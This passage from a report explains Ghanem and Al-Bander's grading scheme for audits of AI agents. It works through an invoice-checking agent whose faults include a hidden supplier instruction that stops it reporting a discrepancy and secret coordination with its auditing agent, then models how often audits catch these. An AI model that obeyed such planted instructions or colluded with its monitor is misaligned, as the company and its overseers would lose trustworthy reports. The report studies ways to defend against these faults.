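Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to include a separate statement of whether the observation was complete, what it was meant to cover, and what was left out and why. A record without this statement can support conclusions only about what was observed.

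### The procurement example

To illustrate the scheme, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports discrepancies. Four things go wrong: a supplier stops the agent from reporting a discrepancy by hiding an instruction in a note, someone submits an invoice twice with different payment details, an operator rewrites the log, and the agent secretly coordinates with the auditing agent.

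The chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed is the product of three assumed values. The first is the chance that the auditor reports what it finds, which is 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm and 100% for an auditor appointed by a third party. The second is the auditor's catch rate, which is 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9% at grades 0 to 3 for shared components. The third is 1 if the evidence could reveal the fault and 0 otherwise. Ordinary logs can reveal the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice but not the other two faults. The catch rate is instead fixed at 100% for a rewritten log when the records are tamper-evident, and for the duplicate invoice at grade 3 for shared components, where a fixed program checks for it.

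| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
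| Third-party appointee, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

Suppose the agent misses 1,000 hidden instructions. An internal team whose auditing agent comes from the same model family finds 99 and reports 59. An outside firm using that model family also finds 99 but reports 89. An internal team with different technology finds 859 and reports 516. On these assumptions, changing the technology helps far more than hiring an outsider. The outside firm would report more of the hidden instructions only if the internal team with different technology reported fewer than about one in ten of its findings.

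Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting these percentages as expected detection rates. The percentages follow from values they acknowledge choosing, not from measurements of a real system.

### How far the figures move

The 5.9% figure is based on the assumptions that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family share a cause with the agent's misses, and that an internal team reports 60% of its findings. If the first value varies from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros for the other two faults don't depend on either value, but they depend on the assumption that ordinary logs can't reveal those faults.

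The internal team's 51.6% also depends heavily on the assumption that, at the top grade, only 5% of the auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's. A fixed program can find duplicate invoices, but it can't recognise a hidden instruction, so models from other developers have to do that. If those models' misses are as correlated with the agent's as the errors in Kohli's panel were with one another, the 51.6% falls to 30.6%.

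The ranking can change too. Kohli's results suggest that a reviewer from the same model family would catch about 51% of the planner's misses rather than 9.9%. An outside firm that reported 90% of its findings would then report about 46% of the hidden instructions, compared with 30.6% for the internal team on the less favourable assumption. The conclusion that technology matters more than who runs the audit therefore depends on an assumed correlation that nobody has measured for audits of agents.

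### Grades that don't compare

Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that grades on the three scales aren't comparable. Nothing shows that a 2 for control gives as much protection as a 2 for evidence, yet using the lowest grade as the overall grade treats them as equal. If someone split one level of the control scale into two, some audits would get a different overall grade even if the auditor worked in the same way.

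As a result, some audits that fail the suggested minimum find and report more faults than audits that pass. The internal team with different technology fails the high-risk minimum because its grade for control is only 1. But in its worst case it finds and reports 51.6% of faults, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets that minimum and 50.9% for one that just meets the suggested minimum for safety-critical systems.

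Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. The internal team and the third-party appointee in the table both have grade 1, but their worst cases are 51.6% and zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades, and they treat the suggested minimums as placeholders. They still prefer the lowest grade to an average because the average overstated worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, while the lowest grade overstated it in 27%.

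Their model leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that objected to everything would score perfectly on every fault it had evidence for. They ask auditors to publish a false-alarm rate with the detection rate wherever someone has measured both.

### Testing the grades

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting these faults in test agents, along with records falsified before anyone logs them, and having auditors at each grade for shared components look for them. This would show whether the grade predicts how often the agent and the auditor miss the same fault. Some tests would use panels of three or more auditors, which are needed to address the dispute over a floor.

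Ghanem proposes a similar experiment that runs the same test cases on different pairs: two systems from one model family, two from different developers, and a model paired with a fixed program. He expects measured overlap in training data, model history and later training to predict shared failures better than the developer's name does. He would be wrong if the name alone explained most of the variation.

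Neither experiment has taken place. In Hillier's use of the scheme, a company graded itself, and Ghanem and Al-Bander report this as an illustration, not as proof of its grades. Certisyn also tested its checking software on 60 clean cases and reported no false alarms, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. That test covered four other kinds of fault and didn't measure how often an agent and its auditor fail together.
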